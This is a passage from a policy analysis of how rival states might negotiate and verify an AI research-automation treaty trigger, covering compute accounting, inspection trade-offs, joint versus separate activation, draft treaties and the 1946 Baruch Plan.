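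What states know about each other can also affect what happens if they reach no agreement. Gan, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) modelled how much safety states choose in a technology race, and how the risk depends on what they know of each other's capabilities and on how decisive winning would be. A state that discovers it is level with its rival may cut corners on safety to get ahead, while one that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful. Disclosures made during talks on a trigger could therefore make a later race more or less dangerous.

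Experimental evidence on the underlying theory is mixed. Tingley found that repeated interaction was associated with less efficient outcomes, in line with Fearon's argument, whereas Andreoni and Miller (1993), Dal Bó (2005) and others had often stressed the opposite in earlier experiments. None of these experiments concerned AI triggers. A more direct test would give two teams secret automation figures, have them negotiate a threshold, and check whether they failed to agree as often as the strict-or-loose model predicts. Experienced officials would make better subjects than students, though they too would have no real laboratory to protect.

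## How negotiating a trigger can expose a state's own capabilities

A government can learn about its rival from the threshold the rival proposes, the data it supplies to show its current capabilities, and the inspections it accepts. All three can help the two sides agree on a trigger. If the talks fail, though, each side keeps what it learned, which may help it in a race.

### What a proposed threshold reveals

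Suppose Astria thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Borea is close to automating most of its AI research. It believes that a state in that position ("near") would ask for a high threshold 80 per cent of the time, to postpone its obligations, and that a state with a long way to go ("far") would do so 30 per cent of the time. Borea then asks for a high threshold. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives Astria's new estimate:

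P(near, given a high request) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

In 100 such negotiations, 40 near states and 15 far ones would make the request, so 40 of the 55 requests would come from near states. Asking for a low threshold instead would reduce the estimate to 22 per cent. If Borea made the first request and also asked to exempt military laboratories, and near and far states differed in the same way on that point, the estimate would reach 88 per cent. This assumes that the two requests are independent evidence, which they rarely would be.

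The new estimate can change what Astria offers. In the earlier example of a strict and a loose trigger, Astria offered the strict one if it thought there was less than a 40 per cent chance that Borea was near. If Astria started at 30 per cent, a request for a high threshold would raise its estimate to 53 per cent, and it would switch to the loose trigger. A far Borea therefore has a reason to bluff, as it did when Astria asked for its position. But if a far Borea is behind Astria, it also has a reason to request a low threshold, which would bind Astria sooner under separate activation. The request is therefore probably still informative, though less so than in the example.

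Borea could reveal less by proposing a number that states in either position might choose. For instance, 10²⁶ FLOP already appears in California's law and in China's draft export controls, so proposing it would imply little about a government's own laboratories. Borea could also fix its position before its laboratories report their figures, but it might then choose a threshold that suits it badly.

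Borea may want to hide its position whether it is strong or weak. If Astria learns that Borea is close to the trigger, Astria may speed up its own research or demand an earlier trigger. If it learns that Borea is far behind, it may decide that it can win a race and offer worse terms. Borea can't solve this by sharing figures only when they help it, because Astria would then take silence as a sign that they don't. To keep its position secret, Borea has to refuse to share figures in either case, so a refusal is weak evidence that a state has something to hide.

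### Data that show where a state stands

A state that wants to prove it is below a compute threshold could use what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the register, and the state shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over a year they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the country would have to account for at least 92 per cent of the chips' time.

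The register would also reveal how the country divides its computing between training, experiments and customers, which is a large part of its research strategy. To check the entries, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trusted to keep it secret. They would need the original code, and the same report calls such a facility "a tall order".

Compute accounting works much less well for a limit on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of these methods with fewer than eight high-end chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the imaginary country's yearly total, and no register could be complete enough to rule out hidden computing on that scale. But many ideas that succeed in small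 experiments fail at a larger scale, so a frontier laboratory would also need bigger, more visible tests.

If the trigger depended on the share of research that AI leads, the proof would be task logs, code and instructions, which would show how the laboratory works.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Military inspections create the same difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the access inspections require is often the obstacle to an agreement. They are trying to explain why states spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their armed forces in 2016 when agreements to arm less could leave them all better off. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by giving its rival enough access.

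In one theory of arms control, an agreement must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring makes detection likely enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that monitoring does not give the inspecting side so large a military advantage that it would gain by breaking the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states will not reach an agreement, even though both would benefit from one.

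A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Each round of forbidden research costs Astria 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth 40 more to Astria than getting caught, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. Borea offers Astria a reward for complying and withdraws it if Borea's monitors detect the research, or if the research succeeds and becomes obvious. If d is the chance that Borea detects research that has not yet succeeded, a cheating Astria loses the reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9d, so the reward must be at least 3 / (0.1 + 0.9d) to deter cheating. The agreement saves the two states 10 in total, and Borea keeps whatever remains after paying Astria.

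| Chance of detection (d) | Reward Astria needs | Left for Borea |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no inspectors) | 15.8 | Nothing, because the reward exceeds 10 |
| 30% | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The agreement is impossible without inspectors, but even with them Borea keeps its promise only if the secrets they bring home would improve its position in a race by less than the value in the last column. At 50 per cent detection, the agreement holds if the secrets are worth 3 but collapses if they are worth 6. Stricter inspection increases what Borea would lose by breaking the agreement, but it also gives Borea more secrets to exploit.

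Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, other countries could never be sure his weapons programmes had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help, and Soviet negotiators were reluctant even to supply data on their own missiles.

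Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially hawks who distrusted any agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspections strict enough to satisfy one country's hawks usually reveal too much for the other country to accept. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in historical records, because a politician who opposes a treaty for other reasons can always object to foreign inspectors.

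### How severe the trade-off is for AI

Katzke and Futerman apply this theory to AI in *The Manhattan Trap* and are fairly optimistic. They draw on *Dual Use Deception* (2023), in which Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors need more access when they cannot easily distinguish a technology's civilian and military uses, and that this access reveals more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general does badly on both counts. But they expect a project to build superintelligence to stand out from ordinary AI work, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. It would also have few links to the rest of the economy before it succeeded. States could protect military secrets by keeping the project's computers separate from those that run military AI.

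They also argue that verification can be far from perfect and still support restraint. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold depends heavily on the low value assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. A government that believed it could control superintelligence might well value racing alone at more than 10.

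Katzke and Futerman's optimism doesn't extend easily to a research automation trigger. The same AI agents may do research and write a company's commercial software, so inspectors would struggle to tell the two kinds of work apart and would see much of the company's business while trying. Katzke and Futerman also warn that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power for it.

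### What monitoring costs over time

In Gan's model of a research pause, an agreement lasts about 19 months, and the burden of monitoring can determine whether states accept it. The follower improves through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb, so one that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

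With Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from a race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. Monitoring that would uncover secret research m times a month on average catches a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), where w is the number of months the other side has to respond. Cheating stops paying when

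m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 minus 1.0) and will not accept a greater loss than that from monitoring. Gan sets this loss at 27 × m, so m can be at most 0.056. The two limits meet when w has fallen to 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause.

In the model, monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating at the start would catch a cheat in time in only 32 per cent of cases. That is enough for a government that cares about its average payoff, but one that feared losing its lead even once would probably demand better odds and have to give something up to get them.

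Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. The price of 27 covers only resources such as staff and equipment, and leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe. In Gan's example, the agreement cannot start if the price exceeds 47. A country that valued the secrets it would lose at more than 20 on the same scale would therefore refuse from the start. A rival that gained those secrets would also be more tempted to cheat, so the true limit may be lower.

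In the model, an honest declaration could also end an agreement. If the follower turned out to have as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. The follower might therefore prefer not to disclose its chips, and the leader would sign an agreement that did not deter the follower.

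One of Gan's remedies is for both countries to carry out the same safety research during the pause and let inspectors verify it. This would make cooperation more valuable and extend the agreement to about 25 months. Inspectors would have to examine the safety programmes as well, but Gan calculates that the agreement would still last longer if this raised monitoring costs by less than 27 per cent.

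### Checks that report only compliance

Researchers have looked for checks that would confirm compliance and reveal nothing else, and some of these checks rely on the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a chip whose rough location can be confirmed by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Another design adds a secure processor that compares a chip's memory with the work its owner has declared. A third limits connections so that a group of, say, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside it. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not easily join other groups in a large training run, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

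Chip records still reveal where the chips are, which would help a rival choose targets for sabotage. The limit on connections would also do little to restrict automated research, since agents that exchange text and code need no more bandwidth than a chatbot.

An agreed test could run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. One government would supply the questions and the other the model, and the chip would output only whether the score exceeded the threshold. Even with only yes-or-no answers, a rival that could repeat the test with different thresholds could halve the range of possible scores each time. Seven tests would locate a score between 0 and 100 to within one point. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the threshold and the number of tests in advance. Even then, the date of the first "yes" would show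 how fast the developer was progressing.

Scher suggests something similar for research itself, with an AI system that reads a laboratory's code and experiment logs and reports only possible violations to inspectors. Both governments would have to trust that the system read everything and that nobody had tampered with it. Its reports could also be revealing. One of Scher's examples is a notice that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm, from which a rival would learn that the algorithm existed and where to look for it.

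Few of these checks are ready for use between hostile states. Inspectors could count chips in known data centres immediately. Nvidia's chips already support sealed environments, but in November 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expressed doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. It also said that most of the approaches it described would need years of work. In June 2026 Scher still listed checks on how chips are used among those that need significant research first. Companies already use AI to review code for bugs, but reviewing code for a foreign government is much harder.

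### Evaluators inside the laboratories

People can do some of this work without new technology. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

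This arrangement has precedents. Scher points out that American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that outsiders can measure research automation from inside a laboratory and publish a conclusion. But METR and Anthropic are both American, and METR was there by invitation. No known case involves an evaluator who reports to a rival government.

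An evaluator who sees how a laboratory trains its models could later describe it to a government, and no seal can prevent that. The laboratory can limit the damage by controlling what the evaluator sees or publishes, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. But the more it withholds, the less the other state can rely on the result. Evaluators from a third country might be easier to accept, although both governments would still worry about whom they talked to.

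China would also have to create a new right of access. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory under current rules. He noted that Amodei combines his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. He expected Beijing to weigh the competitive effects along with the safety benefits. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an evaluator's reports would help Washington decide what to block next.

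### Sites that nobody has declared

All these checks apply only to chips and laboratories that inspectors know about. Scher examined 28 ways to verify a ban on some kinds of AI research and concluded that secret data centres are the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find them, while automated checks would suit declared laboratories. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be overall.

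The problem gets worse as research becomes more automated. While progress still depends on people, governments can keep track of the relevant experts (perhaps tens of thousands, Scher estimates) and interview them about their work. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. A research automation trigger would therefore fire at about the time that tracking and interviewing experts, one of the better ways to find cheats, was becoming less useful.

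Inspectors looking for hidden chips would also want to enter places with no declared connection to AI, including military bases, where a state has the most to lose from a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one.

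## Draft agreements in which one state's crossing binds all

Inspections make cheating riskier, and a treaty's terms can also make it less tempting. Under separate activation, the state that crosses the threshold first must stop alone while its rival catches up, which gives it a good reason to hide the crossing. Joint activation removes that penalty by stopping both states on the same day. No agreement of this kind has governed AI, so the evidence consists of draft texts and reasoning about how states would respond to them.

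### Waiting for a crossing or setting limits now

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which the Existential Risk Observatory posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to joint activation, because all signatories would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and other countries would decide when AI had reached that point. Developers could still train systems built for a single task, such as finding new medicines. They could also train a general system if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent, which the proposal gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

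That last exemption could undo the joint halt. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a claim of one chance in 50,000 would rest largely on the regulator's judgement. If each country's regulator judged its own companies, a lenient regulator could let its country's laboratories continue while the rival's remained halted.

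MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets limits from the day it takes effect. The drafters would prefer to limit what systems can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it, so they limit compute. The draft caps new training at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of older models at 10²³ FLOP. It also bans research into better training methods and gives states 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to declared sites.

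The drafters' argument against waiting is a serious objection to a research automation trigger, because enforcement is easiest before the trigger would fire. Before dangerous systems exist, inspectors only need to stop people from training them. Once a system can automate much of AI research, inspectors also have to watch what existing systems are doing, which is far more intrusive.

Acting early would be politically difficult because the limits would fall below what laboratories already do. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the drafters accept that neither government is worried enough to sign. They also say the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This seems only partly right. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead but could keep using its existing models, and China could not legally train new ones above the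 cap to match them. Both governments would also want to finish their largest training runs before the agreement took effect, so the draft might cause a rush of training before the signing date.

### What happens to the lead

The earlier example of Astria and Borea can show how the rules differ. AI's share of research starts at 40 per cent in Astria and rises by 10 points a year, while in Borea it starts at 20 per cent and rises by 20 points a year. The trigger fires at 50 per cent.

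| Rule | Astria, the leader | Borea, the laggard | Astria's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate activation | Stops after 12 months at 50% | Stops after 18 months at 50% | Falls from 20 points to zero |
| Joint activation | Stops after 12 months at 50% | Stops after 12 months at 40% | Stays at 10 points |
| Freeze on the day of signing | Stops at once at 40% | Stops at once at 20% | Stays at 20 points |

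If all states must stop when one crosses the threshold, the leader avoids a period of stopping alone, which lasted 17 months in the earlier compute example. Companies that pause voluntarily face the same disadvantage on a smaller scale. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, and no treaty required its competitors to wait.

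Joint activation may freeze the laggard in second place, an objection the Soviet Union raised to American plans for atomic energy in 1946. How much this matters depends on what the laggard expects to happen without a treaty. In the table Borea is catching up, so it loses by stopping early. If its share rose by only 5 points a year, then without a treaty it would be 25 points behind when Astria crossed and 30 points behind a year later. Joint activation would hold the gap at 25 points, and would help Borea even more if automated research made Astria speed up after crossing. A Chinese government that thinks it is closing the gap should therefore resist joint activation, while one that fears an American breakaway might welcome it.

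### Hiding, accusing and rushing

Joint activation can reduce a leader's temptation to hide its crossing, as some invented payoffs illustrate. Suppose each further month of research raises a state's payoff by 3, and each month of its rival's research lowers it by 2. Under separate activation, a leader that hides its crossing gains 3 a month, because the rival continues whether or not the leader declares. Under joint activation, declaring would stop the rival too, so the leader gains only 1 a month by hiding. If the rival's research lowered the leader's payoff by 4 a month instead, the leader would do better to declare.

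Joint activation also limits how long a state can benefit from hiding its crossing. In the table's first row, Borea crosses after 18 months, which under joint activation would stop Astria too. If Borea reported its crossing honestly, Astria could gain at most six months by hiding its own. Under separate activation, Astria could continue until somebody caught it.

Suppose Borea accuses Astria of crossing, and a successful accusation leads to a one-year halt. Borea gains 24 if Astria stops (12 months at 2) and loses 36 if its own research stops (12 months at 3). It also loses 5 in credibility if the accusation is rejected. If a false accusation has a 30 per cent chance of success, its expected value to Borea under separate activation is 0.3 × 24 − 0.7 × 5 = 3.7. Under joint activation, success also stops Borea, so the expected value is 0.3 × (24 − 36) − 0.7 × 5 = −7.1. The table also includes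 a true accusation with a 90 per cent chance of success.

| Rule | False accusation | True accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate activation | 3.7 | 21.1 |
| Joint activation | −7.1 | −11.3 |

Joint activation deters true accusations even more than false ones, because a true accusation is more likely to succeed and stop the accuser too. Both governments could know that Astria had crossed the threshold and say nothing, and the treaty would never come into effect.

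A state that cared more about stopping its rival's research than continuing its own would behave differently. If Borea valued stopping Astria at 36 and its own research at 24, a true accusation under joint activation would be worth 10.3 to it and a false one only 0.1. The rule therefore works best between governments that fear the technology more than losing the race.

Joint activation also tempts the leader to declare its own crossing too soon. After six months, Astria is at 45 per cent and Borea at 30. If Astria could persuade everyone that it had already reached 50, it would lock in a lead of 15 points instead of the 10 it would have when it actually got there. It might not have to lie, since a company with several measures of automation, like Anthropic, could choose the one that suited its government. Inspectors would therefore have to check a state's claim that it had crossed the threshold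 as carefully as a claim that it had not.

Under joint activation, the leader's crossing sets a deadline for the laggard. If Borea increased its pace from 20 points a year to 25, perhaps by cutting safety checks, it would be frozen at 45 per cent instead of 40, halving Astria's lead. Under separate activation, the faster pace would only bring Borea to 50 per cent about three and a half months sooner. A leader has less reason to wait at 49 per cent under joint activation, since crossing no longer means stopping alone. It might still wait there if it could prepare in ways the indicator did not count, such as installing more chips.

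### Making a freeze acceptable to the laggard

Negotiators could let the laggard keep rising to a fixed ceiling after the leader has stopped. With a ceiling of 45 per cent, Borea would stop after 15 months, 5 points behind. It would also have less reason to rush before the freeze, because it could reach 45 per cent anyway. A ceiling of 50 per cent would let Borea catch up completely, which amounts to separate activation and again gives Astria a reason to hide its crossing. A ceiling lets the two sides bargain over a number instead of having to choose between joint and separate activation. Different thresholds for each state, as in some climate treaties, could do the same.

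A higher ceiling is also less safe. If research becomes dangerous near 50 per cent, letting Borea approach that level adds a second place where an accident could start. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP acts as a low ceiling for countries far behind, but it gives China no room to advance, because DeepSeek had already used about four times that much compute to train R1.

The leader could instead compensate the laggard. Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising incentives for joining an agreement are shared benefits and trade. Sharing AI resources could attract states behind the frontier, and it might also suit leading states that want a bigger share of the world market. MIRI suggests giving members access to shared computing for socially useful applications, and giving poorer countries technical help.

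These offers would probably appeal more to a country with no advanced AI than to China, which has strong models of its own. Access to Astria's best model would be more valuable, but if that model could automate research, it would also help Borea cheat. Another problem is that the laggard immediately gives up its chance to catch up, while the benefits arrive over years and the leader could withdraw them after a quarrel. Delivering some of the benefits in advance would help.

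A state that was behind when the agreement froze development would also have the strongest reason to leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and other states may still sabotage or attack its projects afterwards. The drafters admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sanctions would probably do even less to stop China or the United States.

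### Who would declare the crossing

Rivals may prefer not to report a crossing that would bind them all, so someone else may have to declare it. The forum proposal chooses AI safety institutes partly because they are public bodies, independent of the private laboratories. But they are not independent of their governments, and an American or Chinese institute would be deciding whether its own country had to stop. The South China Morning Post article proposes adding China to the existing network of institutes so that a group could decide. This would require agreement on a Chinese member, and when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, China had no official national institute, but five institutions shared the work of one.

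MIRI has published two draft agreements with different rules for approving inspections. One creates a US–China council and requires both countries' consent for even a short-notice inspection, so the suspected country can block it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and other countries are elected to the remaining ten. Eight votes from a full council would approve an inspection, and no member has a veto.

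A council like that could break the silence between two rivals. But many of its elected members would have no advanced laboratories, so if the council also declared crossings under joint activation, they would lose little by voting for a halt. The leading states would foresee this, and it is hard to imagine either letting eight other countries stop its research. They might accept a compromise in which a majority of the council could order an inspection, but a small technical panel chosen by both sides would judge the evidence.

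Britain has recently offered some of the expertise that such a panel would need. On 30 November 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI able to build itself without human control would be a dangerous tipping point. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control. He wanted the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027, and offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute.

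The compact would rest on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied on a letter from the institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he hoped for an accord at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepted that the world could not wait that long to act.

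His line applies to every country, which fits joint activation, and he names recursive self-improvement as the danger. But he sets no threshold and does not say who must stop if a laboratory crosses the line, so his call falls short of a trigger. Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV, so it can afford to do technical work for others. Beijing might not regard it as neutral, however, because the institute has already tested a Chinese model jointly with the Americans.

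### Countries that do not sign

A trigger that counted any system in the world would let a country outside the agreement halt every signatory while its own research continued. A trigger that counted only signatories' systems would not respond to danger from a country outside the agreement. The forum proposal refers to the point at which "we" get too close to losing control, where "we" could mean the signatories or the whole world.

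Laboratories could also escape the agreement by moving. MIRI warns that even a few leading researchers could greatly strengthen a project in a country that had not signed, and that a signatory might secretly place its own research there. But the forum proposal argues that the major powers, once bound, would have an interest in preventing uncontrollable AI elsewhere. The South China Morning Post article predicts that the rest of the world will follow China and the United States, but does not explain why.

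MIRI's own answer relies mainly on hardware. American companies design most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A coalition that included these countries and China could cut off outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. If a country persisted with such research, they could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk. It estimates in its draft that a pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for a couple of years before the next country caught up.

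Denying chips to outsiders works better against large new training runs than against research by existing models. In August 2025 MIRI's drafters thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much, but Anthropic's figures for Claude a year later make that harder to believe. An outsider that stole a leading model, or downloaded an open one a few months behind, would need only enough chips to run it.

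## The Baruch Plan and the dispute over who disarms first

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union replied that the United States had to destroy its bombs first. Because both governments said publicly that no state should have atomic weapons, much of their argument was about who would give something up first. This is a single case, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) warns that historians have written far less about the Soviet side than the American one.

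### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted the idea of stages in December 1945, when they and Britain agreed in Moscow to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Its work would proceed in separate stages, each building confidence for the next. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union accepted this wording mainly in return for a close link between the commission and the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. The wording did not specify what the stages would be.

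Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, then worked out a detailed plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the government committee that supervised it, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants. The consultants thought inspections alone could not stop countries from making bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, with the plants spread across many countries. If anyone else operated such a plant, that would be a warning in itself, whatever the plant was for, so inspectors would not have to work out its purpose.

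The consultants at first said almost nothing about the transition, and Acheson's committee made them add a section on it. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger, because the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, wanted explicit stages so that Americans could see where they would stand if another country betrayed them. The consultants worried that a written schedule would imply distrust of the Soviet Union.

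As a compromise, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the steps toward international control without dating them. It fixes only the first step, in which the Authority takes control of raw materials. Negotiators would decide when the United States handed over its plants and bombs. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position", which must have been much less reassuring to the Soviet government.

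### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the new commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, kept the Authority but added punishment for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted no veto in these cases because a country that seized a plant might make a bomb within 12 months.

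The Acheson and Lilienthal groups had unanimously opposed sanctions, which they thought unworkable. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war. The veto still took up much of the negotiation. The Soviet Union later accepted that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", but Baruch had insisted on his original terms.

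Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate system of control, including punishments, was in effective operation. This trigger had no indicator or threshold. When Soviet delegates asked when the United States would dispose of its bombs, the Americans replied that it would do so at the stage when the safeguards clearly gave every country security. The commission's first report recommended that the commission itself decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union had few allies among the commission's 12 members and could expect to lose such a vote.

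### Gromyko's counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. He proposed one committee to plan the exchange of scientific information and another to study how to make countries comply. The Security Council would keep its veto.

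The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram and thought it obscured the basic issue of inspection. Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Still, the order the Soviets wanted had some logic. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, explains that in the Soviet view, fair negotiations were impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to pressure other countries into accepting its plan.

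| What states would give up | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The United States explains the basics during the talks and shares more after ratification. The Authority has full production know-how once control works | A committee recommends how to exchange scientific information |
| Mines | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium everywhere, and takes control of them, as one of its first tasks | No transfer to an international body |
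| Plants | They pass to the Authority in stages that the treaty would set | They stop making weapons when the ban takes effect, and a committee studies how to check |
| Bombs | The United States disposes of them once control and punishments work | Their owners destroy them within three months |

Baruch's sequence would in practice have bound the Soviet Union first. The Soviets would have had to show foreigners their uranium deposits and open their territory while the United States still had bombs. A survey of American deposits would have mattered less to the United States, because it had already built its weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have abandoned the process partway through after giving up very little.

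Gromyko's sequence would have bound the United States first, because no other country had bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union would have promised not to build any, with no agreed way of checking. After three months, the United States would still have had part of its advantage, including its trained staff and plants, and perhaps the nuclear fuel from the dismantled bombs. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a plant would need 12 months to make bombs, and by that estimate the United States could have rearmed within a year.

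In 1947, the question of how to treat the fuel led to a dispute over wording. The Soviet Union proposed an amendment requiring the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The American delegate said the real danger was the fuel, which both sides wanted to keep for peaceful uses. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons, and the group could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

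### What each side gained by waiting

How much could be lost under either order depended on how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Wu reports that American estimates ranged from 5 to 25 years, although Bush and the chemist James Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech.

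Suppose an American official in June 1946 expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb in ten years. Under a treaty that took effect a year later and allowed four years for the transition, the United States would have given up its last bomb in June 1951, five years before the official expected a Soviet one. But if the Soviet programme had continued in secret at its actual pace, the Soviet Union could have tested a bomb 22 months before that date.

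The mistake made delay seem low-risk to officials in Washington, who thought they could insist on their own terms. Delay also helped the Soviet Union, because its laboratories could keep working towards a bomb without interference while the talks continued. Soviet negotiators may not have known how far the programme had got, but their superiors presumably did. The United States also kept working on its weapons, and tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch spoke.

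### The vote and the end of the talks

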